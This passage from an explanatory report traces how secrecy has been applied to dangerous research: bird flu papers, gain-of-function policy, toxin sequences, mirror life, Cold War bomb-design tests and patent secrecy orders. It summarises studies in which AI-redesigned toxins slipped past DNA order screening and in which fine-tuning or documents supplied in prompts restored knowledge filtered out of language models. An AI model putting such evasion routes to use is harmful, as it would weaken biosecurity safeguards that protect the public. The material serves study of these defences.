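- Countries with H5N1 outbreaks had supplied virus samples for research, and they expected to share in the results. Choosing which of them could read the papers would have endangered that cooperation.
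- The information was already spreading. Fouchier had described the work at a conference in September 2011, and reviewers and colleagues had seen drafts.

Reagan's 1985 directive had made classification the government's means of keeping research secret, and officials had no ready procedure for a finished, unclassified paper that looked dangerous. In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva concluded that limited distribution was impractical and recommended publishing both papers in full after a delay.

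#### The board changes its mind

The board met again in late March to review revised versions of the two papers. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), it voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's after further revision. NIH said the board had considered clearer manuscripts, security information and unpublished data on the disease, and had concluded that the findings were directly relevant to flu surveillance.

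The board had also misunderstood part of the danger. The revised paper made clear that Fouchier's virus did not kill the ferrets that caught it through the air. National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance* quotes Fouchier as saying that the original version included this but was "not as clear or explicit as it could have been". For months the press and the public had believed that the new virus was as deadly as the wild one. If outside flu experts had been able to read the paper earlier, they might have corrected this.

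The reversal does not prove that the first decision was wrong. Six members still opposed publishing Fouchier's paper, and the others knew by then that selective distribution was unavailable, which left a choice between full publication and something close to suppression. A new US policy on reviewing dangerous research, launched the day before the reversal, may also have reassured some of them, though CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* does not say that it changed any votes.

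The Dutch government then raised a separate objection, telling Fouchier that under European export rules he needed a license to send his manuscript to an American journal. Fouchier thought basic science was exempt and threatened to submit the paper anyway, but then applied under protest and got the license within days. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Fouchier's employer, the Erasmus Medical Center, went to court to establish that no license had been necessary. It lost in 2013, and in 2015 an appeals court set that ruling aside without deciding whether a license had been needed. As with the American cases over cryptography and the hydrogen bomb, researchers still did not know exactly how far the government's power extended.

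### How US policy on dangerous research changed

The H5N1 work became the best-known example of gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The term covers a lot of harmless research, so the debate has mostly been about experiments that could make a virus deadlier or more contagious.

In October 2014, after accidents with dangerous microbes at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It asked researchers who already had funding to pause voluntarily. The NIH later exempted some of the paused projects. It ended the pause in December 2017, when the health department introduced a review for experiments likely to create a more dangerous pandemic virus. In 2019 the magazine *Science* reported that officials had used this review to let both H5N1 groups resume, without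 announcing it. Critics complained that the reviewers' identities and reasoning were not public.

The Biden administration published a broader policy in May 2024, which required both universities and funding agencies to review risky projects. On May 5, 2025, the day before it was to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and told officials to replace the policy within 120 days, a deadline they missed. That September, Reason (2025) reported signs that the NIH was still funding risky work on viruses.

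The White House approved the replacement on July 20, 2026, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), and released it eight days later. It makes three main changes:

- It permanently bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States and for some research abroad.
- It adds review and reporting requirements for all life sciences research, including independent assessments of some projects, as NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) explains.
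- It relies mainly on a judgment of risk, where earlier policies relied mainly on lists of organisms and experiments. The law firm Butler Snow regards this as a significant change.

A list is easy to follow but misses dangers its writers did not foresee, while a judgment of risk can cover new dangers but may leave scientists unsure in advance whether their work is allowed. Some infectious disease experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) fear that the ban will leave the country less prepared for new outbreaks. Supporters of the ban answer that a laboratory accident could start an outbreak. Neither side has an experiment that would settle the dispute, because the benefits and risks of the banned research are equally uncertain.

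The ban works through federal funding, so it has little effect on privately funded laboratories or foreign ones that take no American grants. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the policy also does not prohibit the use of AI in biology, including research done entirely on computers, but that an interagency group will monitor it.

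### The botulinum toxin sequence

In October 2013, the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers on what Stephen Arnon's team at the California Department of Public Health took to be a new type of botulinum toxin, found in a sample from a sick baby. At Arnon's request, the journal left out the genetic sequence. Botulinum is the most poisonous substance known, and GBH (2014) reports that the team believed no available treatment could neutralize the new type. According to CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*, the team planned to withhold the sequence until someone had developed an effective antitoxin.

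The journal normally required authors to publish such sequences. Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013), in *Redaction of sensitive data in the publication of dual use*, knew of no earlier case in which a life sciences journal had removed material from a paper for security reasons. This case was much easier than the bird flu papers because the authors wanted the redaction, it covered a single piece of data, and there was a clear condition for releasing that data.

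Fouchier asked why the authors had not waited until the antitoxin existed to publish. The journal's deputy editor, David Hooper, told Branswell that the editors thought other scientists needed to know about the discovery promptly. The decision belonged to the authors and editors. A federal health official told the journal that the government had not recommended withholding the sequence or set any conditions on publication (Korch 2014, *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*).

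The reason for secrecy disappeared in 2015, when researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the University of Wisconsin found that an existing antitoxin worked against the toxin. CIDRAP wrote that the toxin "isn't quite the threat" its discoverers had described. As with Fouchier's virus, the first account of the danger was wrong in an important way. Secrecy may have delayed the correction because fewer laboratories could check the claim, although testing a toxin takes time even when everyone has the data.

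### Screening DNA orders and the 2025 protein study

Many of the companies that make DNA to order voluntarily check who the customer is and compare each order with a database of sequences from toxins and dangerous microbes. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* points out that government lists of dangerous organisms do not specify which sequences to look for. An industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, therefore maintains a shared database. In 2025 the consortium set up a separate body to work out with outside experts what every screening system should catch. Because screening is voluntary, a customer can still look for a company that does not screen.

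In 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and the biochemist David Baker found another weakness. They used AI to redesign a known toxin so that its genetic code looked different, and The Tech (2025) reports that virtually all of the altered versions passed the screening software at four companies. The team did not make the proteins, so it did not show that they would be poisonous. When the team brought a paper on the work to a workshop that October, Greg McKelvey, a biosecurity official at the National Security Council, advised them not to distribute it.

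The researchers kept quiet for two years while they and the makers of the screening software worked on fixes, much like coordinated disclosure of a software flaw. The fixes helped, but an average of 3% of the potentially dangerous sequences still got through four common screening tools, according to Live Science's *AI can now be used to design brand-new viruses*. *Science* published the study in October 2025 without the most sensitive data and code, which a nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), gives to approved researchers.

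Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the system, which works like this:

1. The team sorts its material into tiers by how much harm it could do, from summaries to detailed data and software.
2. A researcher applies to IBBIS, stating who they are, where they work and what they want the material for.
3. Biosecurity experts review the application and decide whether the person and the purpose are legitimate.
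4. An approved researcher signs an agreement, which includes a promise not to pass the material on.
5. IBBIS releases the tier that the researcher needs.
6. If the danger declines, IBBIS can make material public. If IBBIS closes, another trusted organization can take over.

Microsoft has given IBBIS an endowment to pay for this.

The system has most of what the bird flu journals lacked in 2012. Its custodian is neutral and outside government, which avoids the problem with freedom-of-information requests, and its budget does not depend on future grants. Its task is also easier, because the people who most need the data are a fairly small number of screening specialists, whereas flu laboratories worldwide had a claim to the H5N1 results. The authors also designed the system before publication, so nobody had to improvise one during a public argument.

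An approved researcher could still leak a file, and a skilled team with similar AI tools could probably produce comparable data without applying. Some developers of biological AI models have tried to restrict the tools as well, by excluding data on dangerous viruses from training.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have these reversed, but nobody yet knows how to make one.

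In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, warned in *Science* that nobody should make mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria, without strong evidence that they would be safe. Some of the scientists had spent years working toward making them. Two of the 38 wrote in Think Global Health that mirror bacteria could be possible within 10 to 30 years. Immune systems recognize microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might have little defense against mirror bacteria, and the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to consume them.

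Publishing the warning created an attention hazard, because few people outside the field had heard of mirror bacteria. The authors had a good reason to accept it. Building a mirror bacterium would take years of expensive work by specialists, so someone who learned of the idea could do little with it, while funders and governments had to know about it before they could refuse to support it. The timing also made restraint easier. In 1974 scientists gave up experiments they could have done that week, whereas in 2024 they gave up a distant goal, before any company had a product to protect.

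The warning has since gained wide support, mostly in the form of statements:

- At a meeting in February 2025 to mark Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary, participants signed a document opposing the creation of mirror life unless research shows convincingly that it would not be severely dangerous.
- UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further and recommended a global moratorium.
- The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary promises by scientists and funders, as a step toward stronger action by governments.
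- WHO (2026) published questions and answers on the subject in February 2026, and the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records a workshop on it.

Formal restrictions have come more slowly. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* notes that Britain's main public research funder merely added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told the magazine he was disappointed that the warning had not led to an immediate moratorium.

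Few scientists openly argue for building a mirror bacterium. Critics mainly dispute how far away the danger is and how much other research a ban would stop. Individual mirror molecules can't reproduce, and because the body breaks them down slowly, they could be used in long-lasting drugs. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror enzymes at Westlake University in China, has argued against halting this kind of work out of fear of an organism that is still a remote prospect. The warning also supports continuing research on mirror molecules. A brief by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, published by UNU, draws the same distinction, calling the risk from the molecules low and the risk from self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high".

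The useful research also brings the dangerous organism closer. The UN board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to develop mirror life is growing. According to Science Focus, the board observed that laboratories have already built several of the basic parts, including enzymes that copy mirrored genetic material. Each part has legitimate uses, so a ban on the finished organism does not slow work on them. Carnegie's experts thought that regulating the key enabling technologies would need much more discussion, and scientists and governments have not yet agreed on where work toward a mirror bacterium should stop.

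## Experiments: can outsiders recover what was withheld?

Manhattan Project scientists argued in 1945 that the bomb held no lasting secret, predicting that competent outsiders could work out how to build one from public physics. A US weapons laboratory tested that prediction in the 1960s. The Justice Department accidentally tested a similar one in 1979, when it tried to stop a magazine article. AI researchers now run a similar test by leaving dangerous material out of a model's training and then trying to put it back.

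### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964, the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design an atomic bomb. Both had just finished their doctorates and had never worked on weapons. American analysts worried about the "Nth country", meaning whichever country would get the bomb next. The laboratory wanted to know whether a few capable people without access to secrets could produce a credible design. Robert Selden, an Army officer with a new doctorate in physics, joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966.

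The rules appear in Frank (1967), *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment*:

- The physicists could read anything unclassified, but had to avoid classified material even though they worked inside a weapons laboratory.
- They could discuss the substance of the work with the committee overseeing them only in writing.
- When they wanted an experiment or a long calculation, they sent the committee a precise request. Senior laboratory staff played the part of the Nth country's technicians and wrote back with an answer.
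- They were to assume that any material could take any shape, which removed manufacturing and procurement from the problem.

All three had security clearances, because any weapon design they came up with would automatically be classified. The rule about writing was meant to stop weapons designers from giving away answers through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions", according to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that obtained many of the documents. Dobson and Selden also recorded every building they had entered and every overheard remark that might have helped. They noticed that some remarks were informative only because the speaker worked at Livermore.

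They had a complete early design by December 1965 and submitted their final one a year later, after three person-years of mostly part-time work. They could have designed a simpler kind of bomb much sooner, but they chose the harder kind partly because it was a more appealing problem. F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, two Livermore physicists who reviewed the design, pointed out that a real government might have cared more about quick results.

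In April 1967 the laboratory gave the design a "hypothetical test", using calculations instead of an explosion. Dobson later recalled that James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The laboratory officially called the experiment a success and allowed staff to say so publicly as long as they gave no details.

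The reviewers seem to have been less impressed. Most of their critique is still secret, but in the public parts, Eby and Germain report that Livermore's own calculations disagreed with some of the designers' figures, and call confidence in the expected yield "unwarranted". The Nuclear Museum also notes that experts doubted how well the design would have worked. These doubts do not overturn the result, since a bomb can fall short of its designers' predictions and still be a formidable weapon, but they mean that the comparison with Hiroshima rests mainly on what the participants remember.

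The government released part of the report in 1995. It still withholds the main conclusions, most of the design and the list of publications that the physicists used. Every item on that list was public in the 1960s, but the list would save a weapons program the work of finding out which publications matter. The National Security Archive, which is appealing some of the other deletions, finds it hard to dispute that design information deserves special protection.

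#### What a paper design leaves out

The experiment tested only whether outsiders could design a bomb, so the physicists did not have to make the plutonium. One of the report's appendices puts the cost of a reactor and processing plants to make it at about $60 million, with several hundred staff and fuel costing another $10 million a year. The physicists also had Livermore's computers and expert staff to answer their requests, which a poor country might lack.

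Other conditions made their task harder than it would have been for a real program. They could not debate their ideas with colleagues, and early on they delayed some requests for fear of looking foolish. A government in a hurry would have used more people and let them discuss their work.

Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since Livermore chose its researchers strictly and these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. The three also thought they had advantages over the wartime scientists at Los Alamos, because they knew that a bomb was possible and could read two decades of research published since 1945. Their result is therefore evidence of how well secrecy was protecting bomb designs in the mid-1960s. Secrecy may have protected them better in the 1940s, when much less was in print.

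In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a physics undergraduate at Princeton University, repeated part of the exercise without being asked to. He designed an atomic bomb on paper from public information, and the government classified his work. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI "Born Secret"?*, quote Phillips as concluding that "almost any intelligent person could" do the same. Because nobody built the bomb, his design is weak support for so broad a claim.

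### The hydrogen bomb article

Dobson, Pipkorn and Selden saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing it. The hydrogen bomb is far more powerful than the bombs of 1945, and in the 1970s its working principle was the most famous nuclear secret left.

In a 1976 book criticizing nuclear secrecy, Herbert York, a former director of Livermore, wrote that "one truly central technological fact" about the hydrogen bomb was still secret and that he would not reveal it. York had created an attention hazard by announcing that there was a single fact to look for. His statement prompted Howard Morland, a journalist and Vietnam veteran with little training in physics, to search for it. As Wellerstein recounts in *From classified to commonplace*, Morland spent two years reading public sources, interviewing former weapons workers and trying out guesses on physicists who had no access to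 secrets. Wilson notes that one of his sources was an encyclopedia article by Edward Teller, who had helped invent the bomb.

*The Progressive*, a left-wing magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print the result in the spring of 1979. The government offered to rewrite the article. The editors refused, and the government sued in March.

#### Can public facts add up to a secret?

The government conceded that some of the facts in Morland's article were public, but argued that they could become secret once someone had "drawn together, synthesized and collated" them, as Judge Robert Warren (1979) put it in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* Warren accepted much of this argument. He wrote that Morland had needed skill to recognize which information was relevant and to ask the right questions, and that the article contained vital concepts the court could not find in public sources.

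Warren did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many scientists. But he thought it might let a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get there sooner. If he wrongly stopped the article, he would seriously damage press freedom, but a later court could correct him, whereas wrongly allowing it could result in nuclear war. He called this a "disparity of risk" and barred publication.

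A weakness of this reasoning is that a judge who weighs even a tiny chance of annihilation against a correctable legal error will nearly always choose secrecy. The case therefore depended on how much the article would help another country, and two eminent weapons physicists disagreed about that.

Hans Bethe had told the court that the article revealed ideas unknown outside the weapons program. Ray Kidder, a bomb designer at Livermore, thought Bethe had not seen all the evidence and argued with him in letters, which Morland (2002) published in *The 1979 Bethe - Kidder Correspondence*. Kidder sent Bethe magazine and journal articles that, in his view, had already revealed the principle, and reported that German scientists had worked it out while studying fusion power. Bethe replied that a foreign reader would have to be "very astute" to combine the articles, and that the most creative scientists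 rarely read such magazines.

They agreed about what each article contained, as Kidder then pointed out, but disagreed about how likely one person was to collect them all and draw the right conclusion.

Bethe worried about countries such as Argentina and South Africa, whose scientists might be able to use the principle but not discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe later described the same group in general terms as the people whom publication helps most. Bethe was not worried about Germany or Japan, which could probably find the principle but had decided against nuclear weapons. As evidence that the secret was hard to find, he said that France had taken ten years to get from its first atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb. The gap was actually about eight years (he misdated France's 1960 test), still a long time for a country with excellent physicists and a strong wish to succeed.

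#### How the lawsuit spread the secret

Before the lawsuit, Morland's article was an amateur's theory, and readers had no way to tell whether it was right. The government's experts then swore that it was largely correct. Warren's published ruling quotes Bethe's statement that the article described "the essential design and operation of thermonuclear weapons". In the 1940s Norris Bradbury had advised the government to make no comment on the Pennsylvania physicists' book, to avoid this kind of confirmation.

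The confirmation was also somewhat misleading. Kidder thought the government's experts had exaggerated how closely Morland's drawing resembled real American weapons, and that a would-be designer who relied on it would be more likely to go wrong.

The case also provoked other people to publish:

- Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator to point out sources that were already public. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*.
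- The government accidentally released classified material of its own during the case.
- Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, set out his own account of the secret in a letter to another senator. In September the *Madison Press Connection*, a Wisconsin newspaper, printed it in full.

The day after Hansen's letter appeared, the Justice Department gave up trying to suppress the H-bomb articles, as The Harvard Crimson reported in *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*. By then the case had cost *The Progressive* at least $150,000. When the article appeared, the magazine's editors called its publication "a triumph for the First Amendment".

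Warren had expected the Supreme Court to decide the matter. Because the government dropped its case and the appeals court lifted the injunction, no higher court has ruled on whether a private citizen can create a nuclear secret by assembling public facts.

*The Progressive* published Morland's article in November 1979, and little seems to have followed. The reporters at Morland's press conference were bored, and some opponents of nuclear weapons thought he had been rash. Wellerstein finds that no other country developed hydrogen bombs during the rest of the Cold War, except possibly Israel. This fits Kidder's view that the secret was already out and that the shortage of bomb fuel was the real barrier. But it is a weak test of Bethe's fear, because a country needs atomic bombs before it can build hydrogen bombs, and very few countries were trying to get either.

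### Leaving dangerous material out of AI models

A language model learns from a vast amount of public text and can combine facts from different parts of it, which is what the government accused Morland of doing. Zhang and Henderson think the Atomic Energy Act might therefore apply to AI. If people could extract nuclear weapons information from an open-weight model, the model's weights might be "born secret".

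A developer can try to avoid the problem by removing dangerous documents before training. Attackers then have to restore the missing knowledge, usually by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on documents they choose.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested how hard it is for outsiders to recover withheld information. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without material related to biological weapons. Their strict filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of about 6,000, which removed roughly 8% of the main training documents. A looser version used a second program to recheck the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restore the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing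 needed for training.

To measure what the models knew, the researchers used a public exam on biology that is related to weapons but is not itself dangerous. Always choosing the longest of the four answers would score 46%, so the researchers dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly without seeing the question. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer separately, so it could not compare them. Random guessing scores about 25% on either version.

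| Test | No filter | Strict filter | Looser filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-related biology, answers shown together | 43% | 35% | 34% |
| Weapons-related biology, answers rated separately | 36% | 24% | 27% |
| General ability, average of four tests | 56% | 56% | 58% |

On the version with separate ratings, the filtered models did about as well as guessing, and they lost almost nothing elsewhere. But the unfiltered model also scored poorly, so the filtering removed a modest amount of knowledge from models that would have had little anyway.

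The filtered models differed most from the others under attack. Earlier safeguards, added after training, usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant scientific text. They also still lacked the withheld knowledge after the researchers fine-tuned them on harmless encyclopedia text, which quickly undid one of the leading safeguards added after training.

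O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps is not very many, because someone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good data to be harder to get than computing power. Their attack used a ready-made set of documents from a project that had cost more than $200,000, and a set with truly dangerous content would take more expertise to assemble. They did not release the text their filter had removed, much as the government withheld the Livermore physicists' reading list.

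Filtering did little when the missing information was supplied in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of scientific papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant summary with each question. Another safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, prevented this, but no combination of defenses worked when the model was both fine-tuned and given the text. An attacker who already has the right document may not need a model to read it, so this weakness matters most when a model can find and combine documents that its user would have missed.

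Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on behavior. Other researchers found that removing toxic text from training data sometimes made models easier to provoke into bad behavior. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference arises because a model can learn to be offensive from almost any text, while precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents.

#### Results from 2026

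In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered medical knowledge out of training data as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which did less damage to the models' other abilities. Filtering became more effective as models grew, even though larger models might be expected to fill the gaps in their training more easily. For the largest models, it slowed the learning of medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would have.

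In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went beyond filtering and trained a model to be worse at medical text while it learned everything else. An attacker then needed more than 20 times as much medical fine-tuning data to match an unfiltered model on that text as after filtering alone. Their model had only 1 billion parameters.

Developers who discover a dangerous ability after training have fewer options. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) tested ways of deleting knowledge from finished models, using harmless knowledge in place of dangerous knowledge. No method could be applied after an evaluation had found a problem while also resisting attack and leaving useful skills intact.

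Studies of biological models are less encouraging. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) describes how the developers of the genome model Evo 2 left viruses that infect animals and plants out of its training data. But *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning protein models on excluded data restored almost all of their performance.

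Filtering also deprives legitimate scientists of the missing knowledge, and serving them has required a second training run. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a method that produces several versions of a model from one run, each with knowledge of different subjects. The versions closely matched models trained separately on filtered data. A developer could, for example, give only vetted users a version that includes virology.

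### What the tests share and where they disagree

In all of these tests, the outsiders knew that what they were looking for existed, and they stopped well short of causing harm. The Livermore physicists produced a design, Morland an article, and the AI researchers exam scores. The planned tests also gave the outsiders help they might not have in practice, such as free manufacturing or an expensive set of documents. The tests are therefore better evidence about whether people can recover knowledge than about whether they can use it.

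The nuclear cases involved people with different levels of skill, but the results are compatible because the tasks also differed. Livermore used some of the best young physicists in the country to produce a detailed design, while Morland, who had hardly studied physics, was looking for a principle. Both efforts took years, which supports Warren's point that secrecy can gain time even when the pieces are public.

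The nuclear and AI results differ more seriously on how outsiders' ability affects what they can recover. Better physicists are better at working out what is missing from public sources, yet Rathi and Radford found that filtering held back larger models more. One likely explanation is that the AI tests mostly measured what a model had learned from its training text, whereas Dobson, Selden and Morland could look things up, reason about them for months and ask for help. AI systems in 2026 can also search and work through long problems. O'Brien and colleagues' small models could do neither, so we cannot infer from their resistance to fine-tuning whether a frontier model with access to published sources could reconstruct what its developer had removed.

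## Statistics: what happened to inventions placed under secrecy orders

The US government has placed many thousands of inventions under secrecy orders since 1940, enough for economists to estimate how secrecy affects later invention on average.

### How a secrecy order works

In July 1940, soon after the fall of France, Congress revived a patent secrecy scheme from the end of the First World War. Patent examiners sent applications related to national defense to technical staff from four government agencies. One agency's recommendation was enough to make an invention secret, but all four had to agree to release it early, and inventors could not appeal. From 1941, an inventor who disclosed a secret invention risked two years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

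The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 continued the system in peacetime and added a right of appeal. The US Patent and Trademark Office describes the current procedure in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025):

1. The head of an interested government agency decides that publishing an invention would harm national security.
2. The Commissioner for Patents must then issue a secrecy order. The office neither publishes the application nor grants the patent, although examiners can keep working on it until it is ready to be granted.
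3. The order lasts a year, and the agency can renew it for as long as it thinks necessary.
4. The inventor can ask for permission to disclose the invention, or for an end to the order. The patent office forwards the request to the defense agency concerned, which decides. The office expects only about five requests a year to lift an order.

Some orders are much stricter than others. The mildest type mainly prevents illegal exports and otherwise allows wide use of the invention. Another type treats the application like any other classified document, and a general order covers cases that fit neither.

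During the war, inventors could offer a secret invention to the government and seek payment for its use, but only if they eventually received a patent. Under present law they can, at least in theory, request compensation for the damage a secrecy order causes, according to the law review article *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (2026).

In *Invention Secrecy Activity*, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, publishes the patent office's yearly figures:

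| Fiscal year | New orders | New orders on private inventors | Orders lifted | In force at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 21 | 8 | 5,915 |
| 2021 | 61 | 29 | 0 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 1 | 6 | 6,057 |
| 2023 | 125 | 25 | 27 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 356 | 0 | 40 | 6,471 |

The Navy and the Air Force requested 281 of the 356 new orders in 2024, and 145 of the 356 were of the mildest type. Only secondary sources are available for fiscal 2025. *National Security and the Suppression of Invention*, a 2024 web article that has evidently been updated since, gives 102 new orders, 30 lifted and 6,543 in force, which is consistent with the 2024 total. The video *Your patent sucks* also gives 6,543 in force, and gives 18 new orders on private inventors.

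Most orders cover inventions by government employees or contractors. The patent office calls the others "John Doe" orders, and the Federation of American Scientists considers them constitutionally suspect because they stop private citizens from speaking. The 1978 order on a cryptographer was short-lived, but some last for decades. Release may come too late to be of much use. When the Federation asked whether any invention released in 2018 had since received a patent, the patent office had no record of one.

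### The wartime orders

The patent office made about one in 25 applications secret during the Second World War, compared with about one in 5,000 between 2005 and 2015. Its roughly 11,200 wartime orders covered subjects including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. It lifted nearly all of them on November 30, 1945.

In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) used that sudden end to measure the effects of secrecy. Surviving government records identify 8,475 of the secret applications, and 6,353 of these had become patents by 1979. Two applications on cryptography stayed secret until 2000. Gross left out the Manhattan Project's patents because most of them remained secret after 1945.

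Officials chose important inventions for secrecy orders. Later patents cited these inventions as related earlier work more than one and a half times as often as typical patents from the same field and year. Secrecy did not cause the higher citation rate, so a simple comparison between secret and public patents would be misleading.

Gross got around the problem in two ways:

- The comparison group included 13,131 patents that officials had formally reviewed for secrecy and decided to leave public. These were also more important than average.
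- Gross compared long secrecy with short secrecy. An application from 1940 could stay secret for five years, while one from early 1945 came out within months. If secrecy discourages later work, secret patents from 1940 should do worse than those from 1945, relative to the reviewed patents from the same years.

#### Later inventions by other people

In the full sample, Gross found no effect of longer secrecy on whether later patents cited an invention, but he did find one among firms and inventors without wartime government research contracts. Their secret patents from 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely ever to be cited than reviewed patents that stayed public. Their secret patents from 1945 were about 6 points more likely to be cited, as we might expect if officials picked important inventions and kept them secret only briefly. The difference between long secrecy (1940) and short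 secrecy (1945) is therefore about 13 points.

Contractors could ask permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers, which may be why their inventions were not harmed in the same way. If so, giving vetted users access removed much of the harm. But unlike other firms, contractors also had the government as a customer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sharing.

The loss was mainly in patents that other inventors filed three or four years later, and after that the difference faded. Gross concludes that secrecy prevented a generation of follow-on inventions but did not make people permanently forget the original ones.

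#### The firms' own patenting

Gross also compared firms' patenting before and after the war. Firms were less likely to patent in a field again if more of their wartime applications in that field had been made secret. The table shows how many percentage points the chance of patenting there fell for each additional 10% of a firm's wartime applications that became secret.

| Firms | 1946–50 | 1951–55 | 1956–60 |
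|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.7 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Without government research contracts | 4.0 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| Small (fewer than 20 patents before 1940) | 6.7 | 6.5 | 4.0 |

Gross found no statistically significant effect for large firms or contractors. Some affected firms stopped patenting, especially small ones that had worked in a single field. We can't tell from patents alone whether these firms invented less or kept their inventions secret. Gross thinks they did less research, because a switch to trade secrets should have shown up more strongly among large firms.

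#### Commercial use

The evidence on sales comes only from the chemical company Du Pont. Gross took 572 new chemical terms from the titles of wartime patents, from Du Pont and others, and looked for them in five Du Pont product catalogs. About 10% of the terms from patents that officials had never reviewed appeared in the catalogs. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but by 1949 there was no significant difference between the two groups. Secrecy therefore seems to have delayed products by a few years. Customers may have lost less than the inventors, because another company could have sold a substitute.

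#### Whether the secrets stayed secret

Gross tested whether knowledge leaked into public view by tracking 1,143 terms that first appeared in patent titles during the war. Until 1945, terms from secret patents were no more common than other new terms, either in the text of public patents or in the millions of books Google has scanned. In 1945 their use jumped, and it stayed higher for at least ten years. Terms from patents that officials had reviewed but left public did not show this jump in the scanned books.

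This is good evidence that the knowledge stayed out of print, but secrecy orders were only part of the reason. Military classification also loosened when the war ended, so some of the jump would probably have happened without the orders. The test also can't detect spying, because spies don't publish the information they steal. And Gross left out the Manhattan Project, from which we know foreign agents obtained secrets.

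### Orders under the 1951 Act

*Do patents enable disclosure?* (de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2024) looks at more recent orders and identifies 2,542 patents, filed between 1982 and 2000, that the government had kept secret and later released. The orders lasted about four years on average, and the longest lasted 23.

Nobody can cite an invention that is still secret, so researchers counted citations to the older, public patents that secret inventions built on. For example, a secret radar patent might build on an older public one. If publishing the radar patent would have inspired further work, some of that work would also have cited the older patent. Keeping the radar patent secret should therefore reduce the number of citations the older one receives.

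The study matched each secret patent with public patents from the same technical class and year, using only public patents handled by examiners who had also handled secret applications. It then matched the older patents that the two groups had cited, requiring the same class, the same year and exactly the same number of citations before the secrecy order began. The main analysis used only orders that lasted at least three years, which left 505 older patents linked to secret inventions and 1,244 linked to public ones.

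Both groups had averaged 2.81 citations beforehand. While the orders were in force, the patents linked to secret inventions received 1.35 fewer citations than the others. De Rassenfosse and colleagues call this a reduction of about 40%, measured against the whole sample's average of 3.31. The reduction is about 36% against the public group's average of 3.72, and 29% when estimated with a statistical method better suited to counts.

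Lifting the orders did not close the gap, which had grown to about 2.5 citations five years after publication. This is somewhat worse than Gross found, but Gross compared longer with shorter secrecy, while this study compared secrecy with normal publication.

Several checks support the result:

- Orders that lasted less than a year had no detectable effect. Patents in this period remained unpublished until they were granted, which usually took about two years, so a short order kept nothing hidden that would otherwise have been public.
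- The researchers also counted later patents with similar text, whether or not these cited the older ones, and again found fewer.
- Defense contractors might have kept inventing but had their own new patents made secret. But citations fell at least as much among organizations that did no research for the Defense Department.
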